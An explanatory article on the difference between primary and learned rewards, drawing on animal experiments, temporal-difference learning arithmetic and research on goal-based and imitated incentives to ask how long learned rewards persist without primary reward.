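# Primary, learned and imagined reward: what sustains behaviour when promised rewards rarely arrive

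## What is the difference between a primary reward and a learned one?

In psychology and the study of learning machines, a reward is something that makes an agent more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to it. Some rewards do this without any earlier training, as food does for a hungry rat. Others do it only because of what the agent has learned, as when a cat comes running at the sound of a tin opener. Psychologists call the food a primary reinforcer, or primary reward, and the sound a conditioned or secondary reinforcer, or learned reward. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has a similar distinction. Researchers have long disagreed about how far learned rewards go on depending on primary ones, and they disagree most about cases where the primary reward rarely arrives.

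Lottery play is an everyday example. In *‘Stubborn’ man finally wins millions after playing same lottery numbers*, Keller reported on an Ohio man who played one set of numbers for 22 years. He spent about $10 a month, or roughly $2,600, and won mostly small prizes until he hit a $3.5 million jackpot. He attributed his persistence to stubbornness. The case made the news only because he won. Many more people play for just as long and never win much, and a ticket returns on average only a little over half its price.

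On one view, everything a lottery player finds rewarding gets its value from a few built-in rewards, such as food and comfort, and keeps that value only if it continues to lead to them. Money buys those things, the ticket is attractive because it might win money, and a ticket that never paid would eventually lose its appeal. On the other view, the ticket and the daydreams that go with it can reward the buying by themselves, even for decades, with the jackpot playing almost no part. The same disagreement exists about brains in general. Herd argued in *Human preferences as RL critic values* that people can learn to value ideas as abstract as freedom, and the neuroscientist O'Reilly replied that only a strong grounding in survival would stop such a system from rewarding itself for nothing.

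### Three meanings of "reward"

Arguments about grounding go wrong when they confuse two meanings of "reward". A reward can be an event in the world, such as a pellet dropping into a tray or a cheque arriving. It can also be a signal inside the agent that directs learning. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey of curiosity-like rewards in AI, makes this distinction explicitly and adds that what engineers call "reward" is the signal. The signal can change while the event stays the same, as when a pellet produces a weaker signal, or none, in an animal that has just eaten.

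*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* divides reward into wanting, liking and learning. It traces "liking", the pleasure reaction, to a small and easily disrupted brain circuit. That circuit does not include the large system behind "wanting", which uses the chemical messenger dopamine. Intense desires may be more common than intense pleasures partly for this reason.

Most of the animal evidence consists of counts of lever presses, which measure what rats will work for. What they enjoy has to be inferred. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026), a review of how people and animals acquire new things to pursue, covers only wanting, because wanting steers decisions.

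### The terms

A primary reward is an outcome that reinforces behaviour without first having been paired with another reward. It can be identified by its effect on first contact. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* points out that an animal escapes from pain the first time it feels it, and that a sweet taste reinforces behaviour the first time it is delivered. Neither effect can therefore come from learning.

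The value of a built-in reward can still change. Food is worth little to an animal that is full, and the animal may have to learn that. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then fed one group until it was full and disconnected the lever. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When presses brought food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials, having now eaten the food without an appetite. Food was a primary reward throughout, but the rats learned from experience how much it was worth in each state.

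A learned reward is a cue, object or idea that reinforces behaviour because of what the agent has learned about it. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* gives the example of a clicker, whose sound is neutral at first but becomes reinforcing after it is paired with food. Money is the standard human example, so a lottery jackpot is itself a learned reward. The player pursues one learned reward for the sake of another, and the food and comfort that supposedly give both their value are even further away.

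In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the fixed rule that turns what happens to an agent into a reward signal. A chess program, for example, might get 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Value is the agent's learned estimate of the reward still to come from a situation, so a strong position has high value long before checkmate. The critic is the part of the system that estimates value, and its estimates are used to train or steer the actor, the part that acts.

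Rigoli uses "reward function" more broadly, for whatever numbers a planning brain attaches to outcomes, such as zero for a fridge and ten for the chocolate bar inside it. A reward function in this sense can be learned, whereas the narrower definition rules that out and counts Rigoli's learned numbers as values. Some of the disagreement over whether people acquire "new rewards" is therefore about wording. The rest is about fact, and Rigoli frames it as whether an agent ever pursues a learned reward as an end or only as a means to something else.

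### How a cue gains value

The standard account of how values form is the temporal-difference rule. It corrects an estimate by comparing it with what turns up a moment later:

V(cue) ← V(cue) + α[r + γV(next) − V(cue)]

- V(cue) is the value of the cue, meaning the reward that the agent expects once the cue appears. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate.
- r is the reward signal that arrives straight after the cue. The reward function determines it.
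- V(next) is the value of whatever situation comes next.
- γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks that later value because the reward is further away.
- The whole bracket is the prediction error: what the agent gets or newly expects, minus what it expected before. Neuroscientists conventionally assume that dopamine neurons carry this signal, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time.

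Suppose a light comes on and food worth 1 follows, with α = 0.1 and nothing else of value, so that V(next) is zero. The light's value starts at 0. On the first pairing the error is 1, so the value rises by a tenth of that, to 0.1. On the second the error is 0.9 and the value reaches 0.19; on the third it reaches 0.271. Each pairing closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the value after n pairings is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.65 after 10 pairings and 0.90 after 22. The error shrinks as the value rises, so the agent learns almost nothing from food it fully expects.

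When V(next) is zero, this formula is the same as the older Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972. Rigoli says this rule explains why animals value a cue more when it signals a larger or more likely reward, but warns that researchers have rarely tested such models on learned reward specifically.

If food follows the light only half the time, the light's value stops climbing and hovers around 0.5. Herd reports that dopamine responses in animals roughly fit this, with a cue for a 50% chance producing about half the response. By the same arithmetic, the value of a lottery ticket should settle at its average payout, about half its price. A player who learned only this way, and only from the money, would stop buying. If players keep buying, either their r includes something other than money, or the ticket's value does not come from averaging past results.

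### How a valued cue reinforces an action

Suppose the rat now has a lever that switches on the light but delivers no food. Before the press the rat expects nothing, so the starting value is 0. Ten earlier pairings have made the light worth 0.65. Taking γ as 1 for simplicity, the prediction error after the press is 0 + 0.65 − 0 = 0.65, even though r was zero. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat what it has just done, so pressing increases. The calculation treats learned value and primary reward alike, so food worth 0.65 would have strengthened pressing by the same amount.

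Researchers test for this effect with a procedure that *The amygdala* lists as the acquisition of a new response. An animal first learns that a tone comes before food. It is then given two levers, one that produces the tone and one that does nothing. Neither lever delivers food. If the tone has become a learned reward, the animal will learn to press the lever that produces it. Presses on the other lever show how much the animal would have pressed anyway.

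The order of training matters in the way the temporal-difference rule predicts. In one experiment in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats first spent four days, with 12 pairings a day, learning that cue B came before two sucrose pellets. They then encountered a new cue, A, followed by B, and A later reinforced lever pressing. In the companion experiment, the rats encountered A followed by B before B had ever led to sugar, and A did not reinforce pressing. Under the rule, pairing A with B while B is worth nothing produces no error, so A's value stays at zero. When B gains value later, A is absent, so its value doesn't change. Rats might still work out that A leads to B and B leads to sugar, but if they did, that knowledge was evidently not enough to make them press for A.

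Rigoli uses a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues to answer the objection that a rat pressing for a light is simply hoping for food. Rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which causes sickness and puts rats off whatever they consumed with it. The rats still pressed a lever for the cue, which they should not have done if the cue had been only a means to the sugar.

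Rescorla's 1980 work gave more mixed results. Spoiling the food eliminated the rats' ordinary conditioned response to the cue that had preceded it, but they still responded to a second cue that had only ever preceded the first cue. Rigoli concludes that a cue one step away from food is partly an end and partly a means. That seems fair for tones and lights. For ideas such as generosity or respect for tradition, he only conjectures that the brain generalises from many concrete learned rewards to an abstract one, and he calls this speculative.

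### Four claims about grounding

The statement "All rewards must be grounded in primary ones" contains at least four claims, about origin, upkeep, content and priority, and a person can accept some of them without the rest.

The claim about origin is that every learned reward got its value from a primary one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* makes a related claim, that learned rewards vary a great deal with the environment but are strongly constrained by the structure of primary rewards. The claim about origin nearly follows from the temporal-difference rule, because if every value starts at zero and r is always zero, every error is zero and no value forms. The exceptions would be agents that start with some values already in place or acquire them in another way. Rigoli thinks people can acquire values by imitation, adopting the aims they see someone else pursuing. Relief from pain also has to count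 as a primary source, since rats prefer options that bring a signal that no shock is coming.

Upkeep is the claim that a learned reward fades unless the primary reward keeps coming. A miser who first valued money for what it could buy, and now hoards it without spending any, fits the claim about origin but counts against upkeep. The temporal-difference rule does imply upkeep in the long run, because each time the cue appears without its reward, a negative prediction error lowers the cue's value. How long that takes in a real animal has to be found by experiment.

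The claim that primary rewards are simple bodily sensations, such as sweetness, warmth and the end of pain, does not follow from the arithmetic, because r can stand for anything the reward function responds to. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* even treats a program's built-in curiosity bonus as a primary signal, though the program computes it internally. Someone who insists on grounding need not limit primary rewards to bodily sensations either, and O'Reilly himself favours the idea that built-in social motives drive most open-ended human behaviour.

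Priority is the claim that primary reward prevails when it conflicts with a learned reward. Herd accepts a version of this claim, since he expects real rewards and punishments always to outweigh imagined ones. The temporal-difference rule doesn't guarantee this. It adds r and γV(next) without giving r extra weight, so a cue worth 0.90 outweighs food worth 0.5 for as long as the cue keeps its value. Hunger strikers manage something like this for weeks. If primary reward does prevail in the end, it must be because primary rewards are usually larger, because the learned reward is no longer being reinforced, or because brains contain some safeguard that the rule leaves out.

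### Two ways a promise fails

A promised reward may never arrive, as when a lottery ticket loses or pressing a lever does nothing. It may also arrive but feel worse than expected, as when a winner finds that the money changes less than he had imagined.

If a cue worth 0.90 appears and nothing follows, r is zero and the prediction error is −0.90. Learning from that error should weaken the behaviour, though the behaviour can intensify in the short run. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which sets out Rolls's theory of emotion, describes "frustrative non-reward", the state of an animal that has missed an expected reward, and notes that this state can make the animal work harder to get it.

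When a reward arrives but disappoints, the effect depends on which meaning of "reward" drives the learning. Suppose an animal expects 0.9 from a food and the food feels worth only 0.3. If its reward signal follows felt pleasure, the error is −0.6, and over repeated meals the value sinks toward 0.3. If the signal follows the event regardless of how it feels, there is no error, and the animal keeps wanting food it no longer much enjoys. Rigoli points to late-stage addiction, which Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory describes as intense craving for a drug that gives little pleasure. Unlike an addict, who takes the drug repeatedly, a lottery player almost never gets the jackpot, so a mistaken idea of how it would feel can go uncorrected through decades of losing tickets.

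## Are built-in rewards limited to food, warmth and other bodily needs?

The psychologist Clark Hull gave the best-known argument that built-in rewards are limited to bodily needs in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). According to his drive-reduction theory, a lack of food, water or warmth creates a drive, and an event reinforces behaviour when it reduces a drive. Anything else that reinforces behaviour must have acquired that power by accompanying such an event. Later experiments seriously weakened the claim that built-in rewards are limited to bodily needs. The claim that all other rewards get their power from built-in ones has held up better, partly because its defenders can always add to the list of primary rewards.

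### Reward as a shrinking gap

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe Hull's idea in terms of setpoints. The brain stores a desired level for each need, and the drive is the gap between the present level and that setpoint. With two needs, hunger and thirst, the simplest version treats the total gap as a straight-line distance:

D = √(h² + t²)

reward = D before − D after

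Here h is the animal's shortage of food and t is its shortage of water. Suppose h is 3 and t is 4, so that D is 5. One unit of water lowers t to 3 and D to about 4.24, which makes the water worth 0.76. One unit of food lowers h to 2 and D to about 4.47, which makes the food worth 0.53, so the animal should choose water. Once both shortages are gone, more food or water would push the animal past its setpoint and count as a punishment.

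Under this formula, the same pellet has different values at different times, which a fixed reward per pellet can't capture. Most laboratory experiments would not distinguish the formula from a fixed reward. A thirsty monkey that can earn only water reduces its gap by exactly the amount it drinks, so the gap reduction and the "reward" are the same number. The two numbers differ when the monkey is nearly full, but Juechems and Summerfield point out that researchers have usually ended the session by then.

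The formula also makes a prediction that is easy to test. Anything that changes neither h nor t should be worth nothing.

### Rewards that meet no need

In 1950 Sheffield and Roby reported that hungry rats drank saccharin in preference to water and learned a maze to get it, although saccharin has no calories and passes through the body unchanged. They concluded that its sweet taste was a primary reward. A follower of Hull could answer that sweetness was a learned reward, because sweet things had usually fed these rats, starting with their mothers' milk. Swithers and Davidson, psychologists at Purdue University, have since proposed that animals do use sweetness to predict calories. But a learned reward should extinguish when the calories stop coming, and the hungry rats kept working for saccharin.

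Their conclusion is probably right, but persistence is weak evidence for it. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series on landmark studies of eating and drinking, describes experiments by Sclafani and Nissenbaum in which rats drank a flavoured solution while a tube delivered carbohydrate into their stomachs. The rats learned to prefer that flavour, and still preferred it through 4 to 40 days of testing without the carbohydrate. So a learned preference can also persist after the reward stops. A better reason to accept the conclusion is that sweetness reinforces behaviour from the first taste.

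The stomach infusions posed a different problem for Hull because they reinforced a flavour in rats that had unlimited access to a complete diet, and so had no obvious need to reduce. These rats still showed a 96% preference for the flavour paired with the carbohydrate. Hull would have expected nutrients to reinforce a flavour without being tasted, but only by reducing a need.

Research on monkeys suggests that primary rewards are not limited to bodily sensations such as tastes and touches. The evidence from sweetness challenges Hull's theory but doesn't settle this question, because sweetness is a bodily sensation even when it meets no bodily need. In 1950 Harry Harlow and two colleagues put mechanical puzzles, fastened with a pin, a hook and a hasp, into the cages of rhesus monkeys. The monkeys learned to open them even though they got no food for doing so. Psychologists coined the phrase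 "intrinsic reward" for this kind of behaviour, according to *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023).

Three years later, Robert Butler shut monkeys in an opaque box with two small doors, each marked with a card of a different colour. Pushing the door with the correct colour gave the monkey a brief view of the laboratory outside. The monkeys learned to choose the correct colour even though the view was their only reward.

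Some psychologists tried to defend drive reduction by adding drives to manipulate and explore. This made the theory very hard to refute, since anyone could explain any new reward by adding a matching drive. The added drives also fitted the facts poorly, because a monkey in a dull box acts to get more stimulation, whereas a hungry animal acts to end its hunger. A simpler explanation is that some sights and activities are primary rewards. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children, too, pursue novelty and surprise with no other apparent benefit.

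He also suggests that curiosity might be an acquired incentive, because a new toy loses its appeal as the child gets used to it. That seems to confuse the value of a particular toy with the tendency to value new things. The toy's value depends on experience, but the tendency could still be built in, just as a built-in taste for food remains after someone loses interest in a particular meal.

Harlow's most famous experiment tested whether infants love their mothers because mothers feed them, as many psychologists of the time thought. On that view, a mother is a learned reward. In 1958 Harlow reported giving eight newborn monkeys access to two heated dummies, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Four of the infants got milk from the wire dummy and four from the cloth one. Both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth dummy. The infants that fed from the wire dummy went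 to it to drink and then left.

If attachment came from feeding, those four should have become attached to the wire dummy. Harlow's result shows that the feel of cloth was far more rewarding, even without milk, though the wire dummy may still have gained some value from the milk it gave. Softness is still a sensation, however, so we can infer little from the experiment about more abstract social rewards such as praise.

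### Social approval

A built-in reward for approval would matter a great deal to the wider dispute, because this one primary reward could give value to almost anything a group admires, and so could produce thousands of motives that don't resemble it. *Social drives 1*, an essay on the brain's social motives, defines "Approval Reward" as what makes people want their friends and idols to like them and think them impressive. Its sequel, *Social drives 2*, gives the example of Carol, who admires Doris. If Doris likes honesty or baggy jeans, Carol feels good when she is honest or wears the jeans, because Doris will then associate her with something Doris likes.

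Rigoli cites the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, among others, for the view that social motives are built in. In every culture studied, very young children, without prompting, help other people and seek to bond, share attention and collaborate with adults. Brain circuits also provide some evidence. According to *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, from a series on brain-like AI, rodent studies have clearly established that groups of neurons, especially in the hypothalamus, can produce innate social reactions. The hypothalamus also helps control hunger. The essay treats a similar circuit for the desire to be liked or admired as likely but not established.

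Herd allows that approval may be a learned reward. A baby gets food and shelter from people who are pleased with it, so their pleasure could gain value in the same way as the sound of a tin opener. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner similarly classed praise and high grades with money as "generalized reinforcers", which gain value by accompanying many different primary rewards. He expected this to make them especially powerful, but Rigoli finds at best modest experimental support for that.

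Much of the evidence offered in this dispute fits both the view that approval is a built-in reward and the view that children learn to value it because it comes with food and care. Children want approval from an early age in every culture, but adults also feed them in every culture, starting on the first day. Devaluation, the test that Parkinson's team used on rats, could support only the second view. If a child lost interest in praise whenever food and shelter were secure, praise would look like a means of getting them. If the child kept wanting praise, its value could still be learned, since those rats kept pressing for a cue whose value was plainly learned.

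A better test would separate approval from provision, as Harlow separated milk from cloth. If approval is a learned reward based on food and shelter, a child should care much more about pleasing the person who provides them than about pleasing a warm person who never does. Running that experiment on infants would be unethical, but researchers could look for households where one adult does most of the feeding and another gives most of the praise, although adults' roles are rarely so distinct. They could also look for a brain circuit that responds to signs of approval before an infant has had time to learn what those signs lead to. For now, there is strong evidence that some social rewards are built in, and it is reasonable to guess that approval is one of them.

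### The reward paradox

A program that learns to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* receives its score as a number, through a channel that carries nothing else. A person playing the same game sees a screen and has to care about the score. Juechems and Summerfield argue that animals in nature are in the same position as the person, and call this the "reward paradox". An apple supplies a taste and an embrace supplies warmth, but nothing outside the animal measures how good these are, so the brain has to assign their value. Some neuroscientists have nicknamed dopamine neurons the "reward retina", as if they sensed reward the way eyes sense light.

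Juechems and Summerfield accept the usual view, that evolution set the rule for turning sensations into reward, for hunger and fatigue, but doubt that it covers everything. They point out that a hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. They suggest that people learn new setpoints, such as for financial stability, moral worth and physical health. A step towards one of these would then be rewarding in the same way that water is to a thirsty monkey, because it narrows the gap between the current state and the setpoint.

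The paradox is less of a threat to grounding than its name suggests, because most defenders of grounding already have in mind a fixed rule in the brain that gives value to sensations. The vegetarian may have the same rule as everyone else but expect to feel guilty about eating the burger. But if the brain has to compute reward, it could compute it from a smile or a surprise as well as from a taste.

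Saying that setpoints are learned also doesn't explain why one person acquires a setpoint for wealth and a neighbour acquires one for holiness. The obvious candidates are past rewards and other people's example.

### Goals with no history

A more radical possibility is that people can make something rewarding simply by adopting it as a goal. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues tested this with fractals, abstract computer-generated patterns, in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2021). An earlier version of the paper, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (2020), reports that a fractal seen only once could take the place of a reward in trial-and-error learning and that it produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep a task in mind,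 may have shaped those signals.

Since the fractals were new, they had never come before food, money or anything else of value. Pairing can't explain why they worked.

Abstract images can act as rewards when they are labelled as goals, but students learned less well from them than from points in two experiments. In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins had students learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct press brought up "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, each trial began with two fractals, one labelled as the goal and the other as the nongoal, and a correct press brought up the goal fractal without its label. In the first experiment, which had 93 − 3 = 90 participants and used new fractals on every trial, students chose correctly 79% of the time with points and 65% with goals, where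 guessing would have given 33%. In the second, which had 93 participants and used the same two fractals throughout, they chose correctly 79% of the time with points and 76% with goals.

Molinaro and Collins tested three explanations for the difference:

- Students might forget which fractal was the goal. They had to press an extra key to "collect" each success, and they rarely made mistakes. In the second experiment they recognised goals as reliably as points and still learned less from them.
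- Holding a new goal in mind might use up working memory, the small store that people use to keep information active for a few seconds. Keeping the same fractals shrank the gap from 14 percentage points to 3, which fits this explanation. It fits others too, since students also had time to grow attached to a fixed goal.
- A goal image might simply be less rewarding than a point. Students rated it slightly lower, at 3.41 out of 5 against 3.60 in the second experiment. The statistical model that best fitted that experiment put an image's worth at 0.94 of a point, but with a range of 0.69 to 1.21, so the two could have been equal.

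The students also came to like the goal fractal more than the other one. They had no preference before the second experiment, but afterwards the difference was 0.65 points on the five-point scale. The goal fractal began as an arbitrary target but had started to become an ordinary learned reward.

In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) varied the number of goal images in a block from one to four. The 54 participants learned less as the number rose, even though only one goal mattered on each trial. A second experiment, with 51 participants, kept the number of goals constant. In some blocks a single feature identified every goal (all were filled-in shapes, for example), while in others participants had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned more when one feature was enough. Molinaro and Collins think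 that people gradually replace a list of goals with a simple rule, which they can store in long-term memory and apply without effort.

They call goal outcomes a third class of reward, alongside primary rewards and those that get their value from pairing. The experiments show that a single instruction can make an outcome reinforce behaviour without any pairing. But the students were earning course credit, and an experimenter had told them what to aim for. Rigoli argues that people who follow instructions in a psychology experiment may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or earn the experimenter's admiration, and that the goal may be only a means to one of these. The students' wish to do well presumably had a history of reward, even though the fractal had none.

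Brain signals don't settle this either, because some activity that looks like a response to reward may mean only that people have found what they were looking for. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) asked people to pick either the best or the worst of several options. In most earlier research, people looked only for the best, so the most rewarding option was also the one that fitted the goal. When the two were separated, fit with the goal explained choices and brain activity better than reward did, although the team also found separate signals of expected reward.

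*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014), which Herd co-wrote, proposes a way for arbitrary goals to remain grounded in built-in motives. People weigh costs and benefits carefully when choosing a goal, but once they have committed to it, progress towards it releases dopamine and reinforces whatever they are doing. The paper's favourite example is solitaire, which people play for hours though they would hardly call it worthwhile beforehand. On this theory, every goal still includes some outcome that matters emotionally, but progress provides the reward from minute to minute. The paper offers a computer model and many anecdotes, and its theory would explain why people finish tasks that they know they should drop.

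### Wanting what other people want

In Rigoli's own account, people acquire incentives in two ways. One is conditioned reinforcement, by which a tone or a light gains value. The other is what he calls imitative incentive learning, in which a person watches someone else pursue something, works out what they are after, and starts to want it too. Rigoli reviews experiments but runs no simulations, so his account doesn't predict how strong an imitated want should be or how long it should last.

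Rigoli's best evidence is a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek of children aged three to five. At first, earning a plastic disc for each correct answer made no difference to how well the children did on a task. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children were doing to get them. Afterwards, earning discs improved their performance on a new task. Because the discs had never led to anything else, he concludes that the children had come to want them for their own sake.

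That conclusion goes a little too far. A child who sees an adult handing discs to other children might take them as a sign of the adult's favour, and approval would again be the reward. For conditioned reinforcement, Rigoli requires a devaluation test before calling something an end in itself. It is hard to see how to run that test with the discs, because nobody knows which reward to devalue.

Other evidence is less favourable, as Rigoli acknowledges. In a 2004 study by Aarts and colleagues, reading about someone who was trying to make money led people to pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. The story seems to have activated an existing desire rather than created a new one. Imitation may also depend on reward less directly. *Reward is enough for social learning* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) argues that people can learn whom and when to copy through ordinary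 reward learning. A child who had found that copying older children usually brought rewards might copy their wants as well, without any special mechanism.

If imitative incentive learning exists, the simple form of the claim about origin is false, because the child who wants the disc has never received anything good along with it. A defender of the claim could say that the disc's value came from a primary reward in somebody else's life. That might be true of discs, but then their value to the child isn't grounded in any reward the child has received.

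### How a means becomes an end

John Stuart Mill described a similar change in *Utilitarianism* (1861), using money as his example. People first want money only for what it will buy. They then come to associate it so strongly with satisfaction that they want it for itself, and many would rather keep it than spend it. Mill was defending the view that people desire nothing except happiness, so he said money had become part of the miser's happiness. He thought power, fame and virtue could become part of happiness in the same way.

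In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then persist without it, which he called "functional autonomy". A retired sailor may long for the sea, though he first went there to earn a living. A craftsman may keep taking great care even when careless work would sell just as well.

Mill and Allport both accepted something like the claim about origin but rejected the one about upkeep. Mill had a mechanism, association, which is close to what psychologists now call conditioned reinforcement, and his miser still gets pleasure from owning money. Allport's phrase describes a motive's independence without explaining what keeps the motive going. Rigoli offers a reason why brains might work this way. Tracing every plan from money through to dinner takes a lot of computation, as looking ahead does in chess, and treating money as good in itself takes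 less. Someone who uses this shortcut might still want more money after they have enough, whereas a planner that treated money purely as a means would lose interest.

Under the temporal-difference rule, a miser who never spends should slowly lose interest in his money. If he seems to keep his interest, the money may be bringing him rewards other than goods. A full safe may relieve his fear of poverty, other people may admire his wealth, and watching the total rise may be rewarding in the way that progress at solitaire is. These rewards would then have replaced the ones that first gave money its value. Alternatively, his interest may be fading too slowly for anyone to notice.

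## How long does a learned reward keep working after the primary reward stops?

Extinction is the weakening of a learned response when the reward behind it stops. Learned rewards also undergo extinction. Rigoli reports that a cue gradually stops motivating animals' choices after appearing many times without food. This supports the claim about upkeep, but how much it matters depends on how quickly the cue loses its effect. A learned reward that fades only after appearing thousands of times without food could direct an animal's behaviour for most of its life.

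### What the temporal-difference rule predicts

Suppose long training has raised the value of the rat's light to 1, and the experimenter then stops delivering food. The first time the light comes on without food, the prediction error is −1 and the value falls by a tenth, to 0.9. The next error is −0.9 and the value falls to 0.81. After n trials without food the value is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.48 after 7 trials and 0.10 after 22. The light loses value as fast as it gained it, since the rise from 0 to 0.90 also took 22 trials.

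If food still follows the light on 5% of trials, the value doesn't fall to zero. It settles where the occasional gains cancel out the frequent losses:

0.05 × (1 − V) = 0.95 × V, so V = 0.05

The light's value fluctuates around 0.05. One meal raises it to about 0.145, and ten misses bring it back down. The rat should keep pressing for the light only if a twentieth of the food's value outweighs the effort of a press. Rare rewards can therefore sustain behaviour that takes almost no effort, but not behaviour that takes a lot.

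Under this rule, a cue's value changes only on trials where the cue appears, however much time passes between them. A light that stays off for a year produces no prediction errors and keeps all its value. An experiment therefore tests whether a learned reward keeps its value only if the animal repeatedly meets the cue without getting the primary reward. Some of the best-known demonstrations of persistence don't meet that condition.

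### Chimpanzees working for tokens

In the 1930s John Wolfe, a psychologist at Yale, trained six young chimpanzees to use a slot machine that delivered one grape for every poker chip (*Natural History*, 1947). *Discrimination learning by preschool-aged children based on secondary reinforcement* (Fort, 1962) summarises a later experiment by Cowles, who taught hungry chimpanzees to exchange tokens for food and then used the tokens to reward correct choices in new tasks. The animals learned the tasks, but tokens that had never been exchanged for food did not work as rewards. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both men's work as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they respond to the food they can exchange it for.

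These experiments show that a learned reward can teach an animal something new. They provide little evidence about how long a learned reward keeps working after the primary reward stops, because the animals could still exchange their tokens for food.

Natural History also described a chimpanzee called Trader, who bartered chips with another psychologist and sometimes offered yellow ones, which were worth nothing. He usually did this just after eating a lot of his favourite food. The writer thought Trader had come to enjoy trading for its own sake, which would be a small example of a means becoming an end, but a full animal loses nothing by offering a worthless chip.

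### Zimmerman's persistent rats

Fort noticed that theorists at the time used learned reward to explain how animals and people acquire new behaviour, but experimenters mostly measured how long a cue could prolong an old response after the food stopped. In 1957 Zimmerman tried to create a learned reward strong enough to produce new behaviour. He taught thirsty rats to respond to a buzzer to get water, then gradually cut the water until it followed only 10% of the buzzes. Next he gave the rats a bar they had never seen. Pressing it sometimes sounded the buzzer, on a timed schedule, but water never followed. The rats pressed often and kept pressing for a long time.

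Zimmerman believed that the durability came from making both links unreliable, so that water only sometimes followed the buzzer and the buzzer only sometimes followed a press. In 1961 Fox and King tested this on hungry rats. They paired a buzzer with food on either 100% or 10% of trials, and then let each rat's bar presses produce the buzzer every time, 10% of the time or never. The buzzer reinforced pressing most strongly when both links were intermittent. Klein had found something similar in 1959 with six groups of rats that ran to a box, which held food on 20% to 100% of trials depending on the group. When he later let the rats choose between that box, now empty, and a new one, those that had found food least often preferred the old box most strongly.

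The temporal-difference rule predicts the reverse, because it assigns a value of 0.2 to a box that held food on 20% of runs and a value of 1 to a box that always held food.

The rule may still fit these results if we separate how much an animal values a cue from how long it takes to notice that things have changed. In all these tests the food had stopped. A rat that had always found food in the box could detect the change on its first visit, but a rat that had usually found the box empty could not. An experiment by D'Amato and two colleagues fits this explanation. They gave rats 30 unrewarded trials in a T-shaped maze, and the rats that had found food on half their training runs showed the greater preference for the old box during the last 15 trials. If those rats had just valued the box more, the difference should have appeared from the start.

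Fort tested the same question in people, with 112 kindergarten children in Northampton, Massachusetts. Pressing a button lit a red or green light and sometimes delivered an M&M. Every child got 15 sweets, but some needed 15 presses to get them, some 25 and some 75. Fort then gave the children two other buttons that delivered no sweets. One turned on the light that had come with the sweets, and the other turned on a light of the other colour. Children in one group had seen their light on all 75 presses but received a sweet on only a fifth of them. In ten minutes they pressed for that light over 60 times more, on average, than for the other.

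The children may have pressed so much because they were working for a charm, with the light as a clue. Fort had told them that playing with the "right" button would earn them a second charm to keep, but did not say which button was right. They might have guessed that the light marked the right one because it had sometimes brought sweets, though it had usually brought nothing.

### Was the buzzer doing anything?

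In 1959 Zimmerman described a second procedure, in which pressing a bar sounded a buzzer and also gave the rat access to a runway. Wike and Platt (1962), in *Reinforcement schedules and bar pressing*, used this procedure to test three things separately:

- whether the primary reward in training had been continuous or intermittent;
- whether the learned reward was continuous or intermittent;
- whether a press brought the buzzer and the runway, or the runway alone.

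None of the three made a statistically significant difference, either alone or in combination.

The buzzer result weakens Zimmerman's interpretation the most. If rats press about as much without the buzzer, their pressing is not evidence that the buzzer had become a lasting reward. Getting into the runway may have been enough to keep them pressing. For a rat in a small box, a chance to leave and explore could be a primary reward, like the view of the laboratory that Butler's monkeys worked for. In that case the primary reward never stopped, and the experiment did not test extinction.

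The runway could also have been a learned reward, since the rats had been rewarded there. Zimmerman would then have been right that a learned reward can last, but wrong about which one had lasted. If rats that had never been rewarded in the runway pressed just as much to get in, exploration would be enough to explain the pressing.

The two results on intermittency are less convincing. A real difference can fail to reach significance, especially in a small experiment, and Fox and King did find an effect of intermittency when they used a buzzer and no runway. Zimmerman's 1957 experiment had no runway either, so Wike and Platt's result weakens the 1959 demonstration a great deal but the 1957 one much less.

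### Why intermittent reward slows extinction

An animal rewarded for only some of its responses keeps responding longer after the rewards stop than an animal rewarded for every response. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect and have studied it since the 1940s, as *Affective–associative two-process theory* recounts.

The simple temporal-difference rule wrongly predicts that rats will quit sooner if food followed the light less reliably in training. Suppose a rat gives up when the light's value falls below 0.05. If food always followed the light, the value starts at 1 and takes 29 trials to fall that far once food stops. If food followed half the time, the value starts at 0.5 and takes only 22. Real rats persist longer after the less reliable training, so their persistence doesn't come from a higher stored value of the kind the rule describes.

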